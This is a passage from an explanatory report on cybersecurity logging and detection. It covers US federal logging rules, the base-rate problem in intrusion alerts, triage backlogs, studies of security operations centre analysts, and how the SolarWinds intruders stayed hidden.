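Money was the main reason agencies gave. Officials at 17 of them cited funding or resources to GAO. One agency estimated that it would need more than nine years unless it had enough money for contractors. An official at one agency expected to have to triple the size of a team to store and analyse the extra data. Federal News Network's *OMB revamps cyber event logging requirements* (2026) also reported that the data became expensive to keep and that agencies needed new tools to make sense of it.

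The cost of storing logs depends heavily on the kind of log. A full recording of traffic on a connection that carries an average of one gigabit per second takes up 10.8 terabytes a day. Keeping 72 hours of these recordings takes about 32 terabytes, and keeping 30 months takes about 9,900. A CISA spokesperson told Nextgov that 72 hours was long enough to check whether an alert was real while limiting the storage bill. But that works only if the alert comes quickly. Most of the intrusions in Mandiant's 2025 data lasted more than a week, by which time the recording of the break-in would have been deleted.

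Records of logins and administrators' commands take up far less space. The five vCenter entries that recorded the copying of a domain controller fill less than a page. The cost of storage is therefore a good reason not to keep everything for years, but a weak reason to delete the entries that would show how an intruder got in. Mandiant recommends that organisations keep the administrative logs of their network devices for at least a year. Price can also determine whether an organisation records an event at all. In 2024, the year after intruders stole government email that Microsoft hosted, CISA and Microsoft tested free advanced logging with a few agencies and later extended it to the rest.

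OMB accepted the argument about cost in May 2026, when its *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (2026) withdrew M-21-31 and called some of that memo's demands, including storing vast quantities of data, "neither operationally feasible nor cost-effective" for most agencies. Agencies must now be able to search their logs immediately for six months and retrieve them, after some preparation, for a year. A year is 28 days shorter than the average BRICKSTORM stay. Under OMB's scoring, however, a system can reach level 3, the highest level with a deadline, with only three months of immediately searchable logs.

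The new scoring removes the all-or-nothing problem by measuring coverage system by system. At level 3, an agency must list 90 per cent of a system's devices and software in a central inventory and have the required logs for 90 per cent of those listed, so it can reach this level with logs for 81 per cent of the system. At level 1 the equivalent figures are 70 and 50 per cent, or 35 per cent of the system. Devices that are hard to log or that nobody has listed are the most likely to be missing, and the BRICKSTORM intruders look for such devices.

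In CyberScoop's *White House charts new course for federal agencies and cybersecurity logging* (2026), a manager at Elastic, which sells software for searching logs, said the change gave agencies the flexibility to fit logging to their missions. Nick Leiserson, a former White House cyber official now at a think tank, objected that OMB had withdrawn the old rule before its replacement was ready, giving agencies a reason not to budget for logging for six months or more.

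On 20 August 2026, CISA published the technical guidance that agencies needed (Barmettler, *CISA's Logging Reference Architecture Is Here and the Clock Just Started*, 2026). In it, CISA asks agencies to judge their logs by whether staff could use them to catch an attack and reconstruct it afterwards (Help Net Security, *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government*, 2026). Agencies must submit their plans by 18 November 2026, 180 days after OMB withdrew the old rule, and reach level 3 by 6 July 2027.

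## When the evidence is in the logs, why is it not read?

Keeping logs for longer helps only if somebody finds the few entries that an intruder caused. The American telecoms company Verizon investigates data breaches at other organisations, and in 2008 it published findings from four years of cases. In 82 per cent of them, the investigators judged that the victim could have discovered the breach by analysing its existing event records more diligently. Event monitoring or log analysis led to the discovery in only 4 per cent of cases.

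Outsiders discovered 70 per cent of the breaches, often after they noticed fraud and traced the stolen data back to the victim. Employees noticed another 12 per cent during their ordinary work. In 65 per cent of cases, discovery came months or years after the intruder first accessed the data. Verizon's investigators thought most victims had the necessary technology and staff but no routine for collecting, analysing and reporting unusual log activity.

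The 4 per cent is probably lower than the figure for companies in general, because Verizon's clients, like Mandiant's, rarely include firms that caught an intruder early. Payment card data was also involved in 84 per cent of the cases, and outsiders can notice card fraud unusually easily.

Later editions gave similar results. According to Security Magazine's *66-page Report FREE* (2010), Verizon found that 86 per cent of victims had evidence of the breach in their log files, yet most took months to detect it. Outsiders discovered 61 per cent of those breaches. Verizon's *Data Breach Investigations Report 2012* (2012), which covered 855 breaches, found that more than half had taken months or longer to discover. The share was only slightly lower, at 48 per cent, among organisations with more than 1,000 employees.

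More recent evidence comes from the *Global Incident Response Report 2025* (2025) by Unit 42, the investigations team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. It covers more than 500 major attacks that the team handled in 2024. In 75 per cent of them, the logs held critical evidence of the initial intrusion. Verizon had asked whether the victim could have discovered the breach at all, while Unit 42 counted evidence of the break-in itself. The fall from 86 to 75 per cent therefore does not show that victims' logs got worse.

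Unit 42 blames disconnected systems for evidence going unread. Many of its clients run 50 or more security tools, and the team had to combine evidence from at least four sources in 46 per cent of cases. In one ransomware attack, the victim's endpoint detection and response software recorded the intruder moving between computers, but the traces of the break-in were in network logs that nobody monitored. The intruder had time to steal data and then encrypt the victim's files. In another case, a criminal group used a privileged account to give itself more permissions in a client's Amazon cloud. The client had not connected that service to its security operations centre, so nobody noticed at first.

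The team made the same diagnosis a year later. Palo Alto Networks' *Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026) says investigators needed at least two sources of evidence in 87 per cent of the 2025 incidents, and as many as ten in complex ones. The company's announcement, *2026 Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report* (2026), adds that in many cases "when we look back forensically, the evidence is in the logs".

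Palo Alto Networks' *2025 Unit 42 Incident Response Report* (2025) states outright that silos prevented detection. The company sells software that brings siloed data together, so the diagnosis favours its products. The 75 per cent figure cannot establish that silos were the cause without a comparison group of similar companies that caught their intruders early, some of which may also run 50 disconnected tools.

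Unlike the victim's staff at the time, investigators also know there was an intrusion, and they usually have an account, a file or an address to search for. Once the invented pump company knew that somebody had misused Ruth's account, it could easily find the 02:14 login. On 3 March that login was one of about 2,000, and nobody had a reason to pick it out.

### How rare intrusions make most alerts false

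Intrusions are so rare among logged events that even a good detector mostly flags harmless ones. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) derives this from Bayes' theorem.

Take N log records, of which a share p belongs to intrusions. A detector flags a share d of the intrusion records, its detection rate, and a share f of the harmless ones, its false alarm rate. It therefore flags p × d × N records that belong to intrusions and (1 − p) × f × N that do not. Dividing the first number by the total gives the share of flagged records that are real:

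share real = p × d / (p × d + (1 − p) × f).

N cancels out, so the share is the same however long the detector runs. Axelsson introduces the result with a medical test that is right 99 per cent of the time, for a disease that one person in 10,000 has. Among a million people, 99 of the 100 patients test positive, and so do 9,999 of the 999,900 healthy people. Someone with a positive result therefore has about a 1 per cent chance of being ill. People who guess a much higher number have usually forgotten how rare the disease is, a mistake statisticians call the base-rate fallacy.

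Axelsson then imagines a small computer installation with a few dozen users that produces a million log records a day. He assumes two attempted intrusions a day, each affecting ten records, so 20 of the million records belong to intrusions. The table shows the results for a perfect detection rate and for a rate of 70 per cent, which he considers more realistic.

| False alarm rate | Harmless records flagged per day | Share of flagged records that are real, if all 20 are caught | The same, if 14 of the 20 are caught |
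|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 2.0% | 1.4% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 16.7% | 12.3% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 66.7% | 58.3% |

If a detector correctly ignores 99.9 per cent of harmless records, 98 per cent of its flags are still false. Catching more intrusions helps only a little. At a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, raising the detection rate from 70 to 100 per cent increases the share of flags that are real from 58 to 67 per cent. At a false alarm rate of 1 in 10,000, that share is at most 17 per cent.

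If the detector groups records in tens instead of sending an alert for each one, there are 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. At a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, the security officer gets 100 false alerts and at most two real ones each day. One person might have time to read these, but Axelsson believed the officer would soon learn to ignore them all.

Axelsson knew of no experiments on how security staff cope with false alarms. He relied on research into operators of power stations, paper mills and large ships, which suggested that most people stop trusting a warning device well before half its alarms are false. He also mentioned advice from 1948 that a burglar should test an alarm system while a building is in normal use, when the guards are accustomed to false alarms. Volt Typhoon apparently used some stolen passwords only in working hours, which follows the same logic.

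His numbers for intrusions are assumptions, and ten records per intrusion suits a quick attack better than a long stay. An intruder who stays for weeks gives the detector more chances to flag him. If he causes one suspicious event a day and the detector has a 20 per cent chance of flagging each, the chance that it flags at least one within 14 days is 1 − 0.8¹⁴, or about 96 per cent. At 100 false alerts a day, the officer would also receive 1,400 false alerts in that time, against an average of about three real ones. An investigator who checked the alerts afterwards would very probably find that the detector had flagged the intruder.

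Records from a real security operations centre suggest that the ratio can be much worse. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers*, collected 115 million network alerts from 2018 to 2022 at a centre that protects an American supercomputing institute with more than 17,000 users. That is roughly 79,000 alerts a day. Slides by Yang (2024) report 227 confirmed attacks from 2002 to 2022, or about 11 a year. If attacks were about as frequent from 2018 to 2022, there were some 2.5 million alerts for every confirmed attack. The chance that a given alert came from a real attack is somewhat higher than this ratio implies, because one attack can set off many alerts.

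### Combining weak signals

Arithmetic supports Unit 42's advice to connect separate tools, within limits. Suppose the officer sees an alert only when two different rules flag the same event, and each rule catches 70 per cent of intrusions and wrongly flags 1 harmless event in 1,000. If the rules err independently, both wrongly flag one harmless event in a million, which at 100,000 events a day makes one false alert every ten days. The officer then sees alerts for 49 per cent of intrusions, or about one a day, and roughly 90 per cent of all alerts are real.

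Two security rules are unlikely to misfire independently. An employee who does her accounts late at night on a new laptop sets off both the rule for unusual hours and the rule for unusual devices. If, when one rule misfires, the other has a 1 in 10 chance of misfiring too, requiring both to fire produces ten false alerts a day, and the share of real alerts falls to about 9 per cent. That is still better than either rule alone, but the pair misses half the intrusions.

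### Tests with planted attacks

The victim of an ordinary breach never learns how many intrusions its detectors missed. Researchers can find out by planting attacks and checking which ones the detectors flag. The largest such test that Axelsson discusses took place at Lincoln Laboratory for DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency. The experimenters simulated a network with traffic modelled on that of a large Air Force base and a research institute, and inserted attacks, including attempts to take full control of a computer. They then ran several research groups' detectors on the result.

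Even the best detector's detection rate varied between about 20 and 90 per cent, and detection fell sharply when the experimenters used attacks that the detectors' designers had not seen before. There was no matching rise in false alarms. Axelsson suspected that this was because the harmless traffic in the final test resembled the traffic the designers had practised on. On a real network, harmless traffic keeps changing as people install new software and change their habits.

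He set a target of catching 70 per cent of intrusions at a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, and compared it with the results of this test and two others. The best DARPA detector came close, as did a statistical model that other researchers had trained to recognise normal sequences of requests from programs to the operating system. Other detectors had false alarm rates 10 to 1,000 times too high, so between one in ten and one in a thousand of their alerts would be real. Most of the detectors that looked for any unusual behaviour were in this weaker group, although they are the kind that might notice a stranger using a valid password.

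The tests are more than 25 years old, so their results do not show how well current products perform. But the requirement that the tested systems failed to meet has probably become stricter since. Axelsson expected log data to grow faster than intrusions, which would lower p and therefore the share of alerts that are real.

### How a triage queue grows

False alerts take time to dismiss, and that time can delay the discovery of a real intruder. Suppose that Axelsson's security officer takes six minutes over each alert and does nothing else for eight hours a day. He clears 80 alerts a day, but 102 arrive. In general, if λ alerts arrive each day and the team can clear μ, with λ larger than μ, then after t days

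unread alerts = (λ − μ) × t, and waiting time = (λ − μ) × t / μ.

The queue grows by 22 alerts a day. The table also shows what happens if the officer reads the most severe alerts first, assuming that 30 of the 102 are severe. He can read 80 alerts a day, so after the severe ones he has time for 50 of the other 72.

| Day | Unread alerts | Days a new alert waits, oldest read first | Days a minor alert waits, severe ones read first |
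|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 220 | 2.8 | 4.4 |
| 30 | 660 | 8.3 | 13.2 |
| 90 | 1,980 | 24.8 | 39.6 |

By day 51 a new alert waits 14 days before anyone opens it, even though the detector raised it immediately. That wait equals Mandiant's median dwell time for 2025. Sorting by severity keeps severe alerts from waiting but lengthens the queue for minor ones, and the alerts raised by an intruder who uses a valid account and ordinary administrative programs are likely to be in that queue.

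Alerts arrive in bursts, so even a team with enough capacity on average can have a queue. In the standard single-queue model, which assumes that arrivals and handling times vary at random, the average wait is ρ / (1 − ρ) times the average handling time, where ρ is the share of working time the analyst is busy. If alerts take six minutes on average to handle, the average wait is 24 minutes when the analyst is busy 80 per cent of the time, nearly two hours at 95 per cent, and nearly ten hours at 99 per cent. Managers who staff a security operations centre so that analysts are never idle should therefore expect slow triage.

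With a second officer, the team in this example could handle 160 alerts a day and clear a 90-day backlog in about 34 days. At the supercomputing institute, however, spending six minutes on each of the 79,000 daily alerts would take almost 1,000 analysts. No organisation of that size could employ so many, so software has to discard or group most alerts before a person sees them. Palo Alto Networks recommends using AI for this.

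Teams under pressure usually find ways to keep the queue short. The officer could finish all 102 alerts in a day by spending 4.7 minutes on each instead of six. The unread alerts would disappear from the statistics, but he would make more mistakes, and nobody would notice them until an intrusion was discovered.

### What analysts count as a false alarm

In *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) asked security operations centre staff what they think of the alerts they receive. They first surveyed 20 practitioners online, asking them to rate ten statements on a five-point scale. They then interviewed 21 people from seven centres, five in Britain, one in Bulgaria and one in India. Five of the centres sold monitoring to customers and two served their own organisation. Most interviews lasted about an hour. Two researchers sorted the answers from five transcripts into themes,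 and the lead researcher then applied and adjusted the scheme for the rest. No new themes appeared after the nineteenth interview.

The researchers reached participants through senior managers they already had links with, so the sample was not random, and most of the centres served the security industry. They claim no statistical significance for the survey, which they used to choose topics for the interviews.

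In the survey, 14 of the 20 respondents agreed that their tools frequently produced false positives, and two disagreed. Twelve found the number of alerts from most intrusion detection systems overwhelming. Five respondents agreed that the tools missed many real attacks, and six disagreed. Practitioners can count the false alerts they see, but they have little way of counting attacks that the software never flagged.

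Some centres received more than 100,000 alerts a day with fewer than 20 analysts. That is over 5,000 alerts a day per analyst, or about one every six seconds of an eight-hour shift. These centres depend on a system that collects logs and alerts from many tools and combines related ones before a person looks at them. One participant said that one in 100 investigated alerts was a real threat, and another said 50 in 200.

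The 99 per cent in the paper's title is a rough estimate by one lead analyst, who said that "99% of the alarms we generate are false positives" but that the team still had to look at them. When the researchers asked what such alerts were, they found that most were not errors by the software.

Analysts distinguished false alarms, which have no security event behind them, from what one of them called benign triggers, where the rule correctly detects activity that is legitimate or that the organisation has chosen to accept. One analyst gave the example of a rule that detects outdated versions of Java. It is always right, but many companies run so much outdated Java that its alerts flood the queue.

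A team can't simply delete a noisy rule, because it might also catch a real attack. One customer sells a piece of furniture called a drop table, and "drop table" is also the command for deleting a table from a database. Every sale set off an alert for SQL injection, an attack that sneaks commands into a database, but the analysts had to keep the rule.

The distinction explains how a software company and its customers can disagree about the same product. A company that tests its rule in a laboratory counts the outdated Java as a correct detection, but the analyst who has to close the alert counts it as a false one. Axelsson's formula uses the analyst's count, because f covers every harmless event that the detector flags, whatever the reason. Reducing f therefore depends partly on knowing what is normal at a particular organisation, which the software company cannot know.

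The analysts often lacked that knowledge too. One team saw a surge of unfamiliar network traffic and asked the networking staff, who sat next to them but didn't know the cause either. Somebody had installed a new security tool without telling anyone. Analysts at firms that monitor other companies' networks see only the logs that the customer agrees to share, and some working for government customers can't see the network diagrams, which are classified.

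Commercial incentives add to the number of alerts. Analysts at monitoring firms told researchers that they pass on doubtful alerts for fear of fines or of appearing incompetent. These firms may have no authority to cut off a connection, so the customer has to triage a list that includes the doubtful alerts. Other centres judge analysts by the number of cases they close, which rewards them for dismissing alerts quickly.

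An earlier interview study, however, found that practitioners did not regard false positives as a major problem, according to Alahmadi and colleagues, who cite *Matched and Mismatched SOCs* (Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues, 2019). The two groups may have defined the term differently. Some practitioners could be counting only the software's mistakes, while those who complain about 99 per cent count every wasted investigation. This explanation fits the benign triggers, but both studies rest on small groups of volunteers, and the centres themselves may have differed.

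### How often analysts judge an alert correctly

Triage can itself go wrong. Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026), in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms*, showed 12 employees of a security operations centre real alerts from their own workplace and asked whether each one indicated a true security problem and why. The employees were right in 83 per cent of cases but could seldom justify their decisions correctly.

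Suppose that analysts correctly identify 83 per cent of both real and harmless alerts. Given 100 harmless alerts and two real ones a day, they would on average pass on 17 harmless ones and 1.7 real ones for further investigation. The share of real alerts would rise from 2 per cent to about 9. But they would also dismiss about one real alert in six, the mistake the pump company's technician made when he took the stolen drawings for a backup.

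The 83 per cent is a rough guide because it comes from only 12 people at one centre. Employees who know that researchers are watching may also take more care than they would near the end of a shift. The weak explanations cause problems later, because a colleague who receives an alert without a sound reason has to start the investigation again or trust the first analyst's instinct.

Many centres give first-line analysts written procedures, called playbooks, for each type of alert. Kersten (2023) notes that playbooks go out of date or cover only general situations. At some monitoring firms, they reduce the analyst's work to a fixed set of steps. This gives consistent answers for familiar attacks but offers little help with an intruder whose activity matches no playbook.

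### Target in 2013

Alahmadi and colleagues recount that the American retailer Target installed a $1.6 million malware detection system from the security company FireEye some months before a breach in which attackers stole its customers' card data. The system detected the malware that the attackers installed to collect card details and raised a high-risk alert. Staff at Target's security operations centre in Bangalore noticed the alert and passed it to the centre in Minneapolis, which took no action.

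So the recording, the detection and the first triage all worked. The malware was not sophisticated, and better logging would not have changed the outcome. Alahmadi and colleagues suggest that the security team in Minneapolis may have been sceptical of the new system's alerts and given this one low priority, which is plausible but not documented.

The system could also have deleted the malicious file without anyone's approval, but Target's security staff had switched that function off. According to Alahmadi and colleagues, most centres avoid automatic responses because they do not trust the alerts and fear interrupting the business. Whether that caution is reasonable depends on the share of alerts that are real. If s is that share, L the loss from leaving a real attack alone and C the cost of wrongly blocking something harmless, automatic blocking pays when

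s × L > (1 − s) × C, that is, when L / C > (1 − s) / s.

If there are two real alerts for every 100 false ones, automatic blocking is worthwhile only when an attack would cost more than 50 times as much as a mistaken block, but the threshold falls to half the cost of a mistaken block if there are two real alerts for every false one. The theft of a large retailer's card data would easily cost more than 50 times as much as restoring one deleted file, but it might not cost 50 times as much as stopping the tills in the weeks before Christmas. A company can therefore reasonably automate the response to some alerts and not others, for example by isolating an office computer automatically but asking a person before touching the payment system.

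A defender can wait for more evidence instead of acting on every alert or ignoring them all. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* analyses such policies because acting on every signal is expensive when few users are hackers, and ignoring the signals makes the system useless. Waiting locks out fewer innocent users but gives the intruder extra time. Sophos found that 79 hours passed between the start of an attack and the theft of data. If an intruder sets off one alert a day and the defender acts on the third, the response begins after about 72 hours, slightly before that point. If the intruder sets off one alert every two days, the response begins on the sixth day, when the data have probably gone.

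## How did the SolarWinds intruders stay hidden?

SolarWinds is a Texas company whose Orion software monitors and manages the devices on a network. Intruders broke into the company, added a backdoor to an Orion update and used it to spy on some of the customers who installed the update. According to GAO's *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022), the break-in began as early as January 2019, and the US government later identified the intruder as Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service. The victims included nine federal agencies and FireEye, the security company that then owned Mandiant. The intruders spent months in FireEye's network even though the company's business was investigating break-ins.

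### From the break-in to the disclosure

SolarWinds does not know exactly when or how the intruders got in. The company reported in May 2021 that the intruders had stolen login credentials and studied its email and software development systems for at least nine months before a trial run in October 2019. For the trial, they altered an Orion release. At a February 2021 hearing, published as the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Open Hearing* (2022), FireEye's chief executive, Kevin Mandia, said the added code was harmless and the intruders only wanted to check that it would reach the finished product.

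The intruders planted a tool in SolarWinds' build system, which turns source code into a finished program, and the tool inserted a backdoor, which FireEye named SUNBURST, at that step. The source code that SolarWinds' programmers wrote was unchanged, so a programmer who reviewed it would have found nothing wrong. SolarWinds' *New Findings From Our Investigation of SUNBURST* dates the first builds with the backdoor to 20 February 2020.

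Customers could download the altered updates between March and June 2020. The release notes, quoted in WHYY's *A ‘worst nightmare’ cyberattack*, listed "bug fixes, increased stability and performance improvements". In June the intruders removed their code from SolarWinds' systems, but it remained on the servers of customers who had already installed the updates.

Up to 18,000 customers downloaded an altered version of SolarWinds software. Some never installed it, and others installed it on a server with no internet access, where the backdoor could not contact the intruders. SolarWinds estimated that the intruders had hacked fewer than 100 customers through the backdoor, based on a sample of records from the domain name system (DNS), which computers use to look up internet addresses.

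Other counts are similar but measure slightly different things. Microsoft identified about 60 victims, and the White House counted roughly 100 companies and nine agencies. The same intruders also attacked some organisations that did not use SolarWinds' products, so the White House figure may include them.

The way the backdoor made contact let the intruders choose their victims. FireEye's *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* (2020) explains that each active copy looked up an internet address containing a coded form of the victim's network name. Depending on the reply, the backdoor either shut down permanently or connected to a control server. Most of the 18,000 customers therefore had very little suspicious activity to find.

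FireEye told SolarWinds about the backdoor on 12 December 2020 and published its findings the next day.

### Dwell times for SolarWinds, its customers and FireEye

The estimated dwell time in SolarWinds' own network grew as the investigation continued. In January 2021 the company dated the earliest suspicious activity to September 2019, and TechTarget's *SolarWinds confirms supply chain attack began in 2019* gives the day as 4 September. By May 2021 investigators had found evidence from at least nine months before the October trial, so the intruders were inside by the end of January 2019. The table uses both dates.

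| Victim | First access | Discovery | Dwell time |
|---|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds, January 2021 estimate | 4 September 2019 | 12 December 2020 | 465 days |
| SolarWinds, May 2021 estimate | 31 January 2019 or earlier | 12 December 2020 | At least 681 days |
| Customer that installed the update early | 24 March 2020 | 13 December 2020 | 264 days |
| Customer that installed it late | 30 June 2020 | 13 December 2020 | 166 days |
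| FireEye | After 24 March 2020 | Late November 2020 | Several months, at most about eight |

Four more months of searching raised the measured dwell time of the SolarWinds intruders by at least 216 days. The new figure may still be too low, because it also counts from the earliest surviving trace of the intruders.

The early customer date is the day SolarWinds signed the altered file that FireEye analysed. If the exploited customers installed the update at an even rate between the two dates, their median dwell time was about 215 days, roughly nine times the median of 24 days in Mandiant's figures for 2020. The backdoor stayed inactive for up to two weeks after installation, so the customers' dwell times would be shorter by that much if counted from when the intruders could first use it.

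Most SolarWinds customers could not have learned of the hack before 13 December, and even then they had to search their own systems. The US Justice Department said it did not know of the hack until 24 December.

Mandia told senators that the intruders had been in FireEye's network for "several months" before the company spotted them, according to Dark Reading's *SolarWinds Attackers Lurked for 'Several Months' in FireEye's Network*. They entered through the altered update, so they can't have been there before late March.

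### Why the activity looked normal in logs

A digital signature lets a computer check which company issued a file and whether anyone has changed it since. The intruders added their code before SolarWinds signed the file, so the signature was genuine. Customers' administrators downloaded the update from SolarWinds' website and installed it, and Orion's own program loaded the backdoor. A customer's logs would show a routine installation followed by a familiar program starting up.

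The backdoor then did nothing for a randomly chosen period of 12 to 14 days. A customer who tested the update for a week before installing it everywhere would have seen nothing odd. An analyst who noticed a strange connection in the mid-April logs would also have had little reason to suspect an update from late March. The backdoor also checked for certain security and analysis tools, disabling some and staying idle while others were running.

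When the malware did make contact, its traffic imitated the Orion Improvement Program, a protocol that Orion itself uses. It stored the information it collected in Orion's own configuration files. The intruders also mostly connected from addresses in the victim's own country and gave their machines names copied from the victim's network. Senator Martin Heinrich noted at the hearing that, for attacks on American victims, servers inside the United States were also safer to use because the National Security Agency is not allowed to monitor domestic networks.

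Once inside a network, the intruders stole credentials and logged in as employees. Mandia told the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence that the only sign of them at that stage was "somebody logging in as one of your employees", and that the pandemic made this much harder to notice because everyone was working from home. Orion servers made it harder still, because Orion typically uses many highly privileged accounts, according to CISA guidance circulated by the Cypriot security response team CYNET CSIRT. An administrator's login from an Orion server to another machine would therefore look unremarkable.

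The intruders also left little evidence behind. FireEye found that they often removed the backdoor once they had ordinary remote access. Sometimes they replaced a legitimate file with one of their own tools, ran it and then restored the original. In many cases they used separate servers for each victim, so a suspicious address from one victim's logs would not have helped another victim detect them.

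The intruders also visited rarely. Mandia described a three-hour visit, a gap of a week and then another visit of a couple of hours, according to Urgent Communications' *SolarWinds attackers lurked for ‘several months’ in FireEye’s network*. At that rate they were active about 2 per cent of the time, so a defender checking live connections at a random moment would almost certainly have missed them.

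### Signals before December 2020

Several organisations did notice something before FireEye did.

| When | Who noticed | What they noticed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2019 to July 2020 | Volexity, a security firm working for an American think tank | Three intrusions by the same group | Volexity gave the group a name, but the Orion backdoor stayed unknown |
| May 2020 | US Justice Department | Suspicious traffic in its own systems | The department apparently did not grasp what the traffic meant |
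| Before November 2020 | A SolarWinds customer | Suspicious activity | An investigation with two security companies found no cause |
| November 2020 | Another SolarWinds customer | A problem it reported to SolarWinds | SolarWinds did not find the backdoor |

Vumetric's *US think tank breached three times in a row by SolarWinds hackers* (2020) summarises Volexity's work on the group, which Volexity called Dark Halo. Yurchenko's *Dark Halo APT Stands Behind SolarWinds Hack, Malwarebytes Breach* adds that the group was after the emails of the think tank's senior executives. In one intrusion, the group exploited a newly disclosed flaw in Microsoft's email server to get past the second login check.

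Volexity's investigators knew that a skilled group kept coming back, but that did not lead them to Orion's other customers. The earliest intrusion came before the altered update, so the group must have got in another way. CISA found that the intruders sometimes got in by guessing passwords or using poorly secured administrator credentials. After FireEye's disclosure, Volexity attributed its client's intrusions to the same actor.

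It is unclear how long the group had been active by then. DomainTools, which analyses internet domain records, cites Volexity's finding that the group remained undetected for several years in some networks. Yurchenko, also drawing on Volexity, dates the start of its operations to the end of 2019. If the longer estimate is right, some victims had dwell times well beyond those in the table, from break-ins unrelated to Orion.

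The Justice Department's discovery is less certain because reports of it rely on unnamed sources. Techzine's *‘Department of Justice already knew of SolarWinds hack in May 2020’* relays a Wired investigation reporting that the department noticed the traffic before signing a formal contract with SolarWinds. According to SearchSecurity, however, a CISA official named Wales told a congressional committee that the federal government first became aware of the threat in early December. Both accounts can be true if the department saw the traffic in May but didn't know it came from a supplier's update.

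SolarWinds has described two reports from unnamed customers that it later suspected were related to the backdoor. The first customer may have been the Justice Department. That would fit an allegation by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, reported by Claims Journal (2023), that customers including a federal agency had alerted SolarWinds to malicious activity on Orion. If the customer was the Justice Department, two rows of the table describe the same event.

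SolarWinds was best placed to connect the two reports, because both came from its customers and concerned its product. But the second arrived only in November, at least seven months after the backdoor was released.

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the Senate committee that his company could see the attack only once it reached a customer's cloud services, and that organizations usually didn't share information about attacks. When Microsoft began to warn federal agencies in December, its contracts barred it from telling one agency that another had been hacked, so it had to ask each agency to tell the others. GAO also found that sharing information between agencies was often slow and difficult.

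Sharing matters because even a weak chance of noticing an intruder adds up across many victims. Suppose each of 100 exploited organisations had a 3 per cent chance of noticing something odd. The chance that at least one of them would notice is

1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 95 per cent,

and the chance that at least two would is about 81 per cent. Anybody who received every report would probably have had two to compare, and could have looked for what the two organisations had in common. The calculation assumes that the organisations notice independently. In practice the intruders used similar methods everywhere, so a method that fooled one security team was likely to fool the others.

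### How FireEye found the backdoor

Three days after the Senate hearing, Mandia (2021) gave a House hearing a fuller account in *Prepared Statement of Kevin Mandia, CEO of FireEye, Inc*. In late November 2020, FireEye's staff received an alert that an employee's account had registered a second phone for two-factor authentication, which sends a code to an employee's phone at login. Such registrations are common when a popular new phone comes out, but someone followed up and found that the employee had not registered a new phone.

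This alert was useful because a person could settle it by asking the employee one question. If a company has 3,000 employees who each replace their phone every three years, it will see 1,000 registrations a year, or about four per working day. At ten minutes each, checking them would take 40 minutes a day. Nearly all of the alerts would be harmless, which is the base-rate problem again, but the employees' answers would identify the real ones almost perfectly. An unusual login is harder to settle because the employee may not remember where they were at the time.

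Almost 100 people worked on the investigation that followed. They found signs of a foreign intelligence service early on, and on 8 December FireEye announced that it had been attacked, but it still did not know how the intruders had got in. The earliest evidence was on an Orion server. With no other leads, the team took apart the update, which contained 18,000 files, 3,500 of them executable. They had to read more than a million lines of low-level code to find the backdoor.

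Mandia adds that FireEye then worked with Microsoft and the internet company GoDaddy to trigger a feature in the code that stopped the backdoor from running. By 15 December the intruders could no longer use the backdoor's original domain, but this did not remove them from networks where they had already switched to other means of access.

### Could a log review have caught it?

Mandia's testimony supports the view that no reasonable review of logs would have caught the intruders. He told the senators that an update from a trusted supplier was "the last place you'd look", and that his team looked there only after thousands of hours of other work. More than 17,000 organisations had received the backdoor, and none of them found it before FireEye. Smith said Microsoft believed at least 1,000 engineers had worked on the operation.

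However, the witnesses had reasons to stress how sophisticated the attack was. SolarWinds had shipped the backdoor, FireEye had been hacked, and both had customers to reassure. Smith's figure of 1,000 engineers is Microsoft's own estimate.

Events after 13 December support the argument that logs were sufficient. FireEye published the domain that the backdoor contacted, and any organisation with DNS records could search for it. The records could also help identify which infected networks the intruders had probably acted in. According to guidance that CYNET CSIRT circulated, a particular type of reply from the domain indicated that the intruders might have gone further. CISA's *Supply Chain Compromise Detecting APT Activity from known TTPs* helped defenders look for traces of the methods the intruders used after getting in.

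SolarWinds' own investigators re-examined historical firewall logs, access control logs and events from the company's central log system, along with other evidence, and moved the date of the break-in back from September 2019 to January 2019. At least some of the evidence had therefore been in the company's records or on disk all along.

These searches are limited evidence of what a defender could have done in, for example, July 2020. The searchers knew which domain name to look for, as investigators usually do after an intrusion is discovered. Until December, nobody but the intruders knew that name, and the traffic to it resembled Orion's own.

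The later searches also had gaps. SolarWinds still could not say how the intruders had got in. It found that they had created and moved files that probably contained source code, but it could not determine what was in them. GAO reported that agencies had preserved their data to varying degrees, which limited the evidence they could collect. M-21-31 was meant to fix this problem. By 13 December, a customer who had installed the update on 24 March and kept logs for 90 days would have lost the logs from the first 174 days of the intrusion, probably including those of the backdoor's first contact with the intruders.

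Defenders could have had rules before 2020 for two of the warning signs that FireEye listed, because neither depended on knowing about this particular attack. The intruders often used one computer to log in to several others under different accounts, which is relatively uncommon in normal business. A stolen account could also appear to be in two distant places within an impossibly short time, although the intruders reduced that risk by using IP addresses in the victim's country. The first pattern might still have been hard to spot on an Orion server, which normally uses many privileged accounts.

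Restricting the Orion server's connections might have worked better than watching them. Customers whose servers had no internet access were safe from the backdoor, so a firewall that blocked unknown destinations would have stopped it too. At the hearing, Senator Ron Wyden argued for firewalls, and Senator Richard Burr objected that the security companies' witnesses considered them helpful but not a solution. George Kurtz, the chief executive of CrowdStrike, which sells software for monitoring individual computers, called network devices speed bumps and wanted more visibility on individual computers.

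Blocking connections to unknown destinations would have made this backdoor useless, but it would not have stopped a group that also guessed passwords. A similar rule could have raised an alert whenever an Orion server contacted a new domain. It would probably have produced few false alarms, because an Orion server has far fewer reasons than an employee's laptop to contact new domains.

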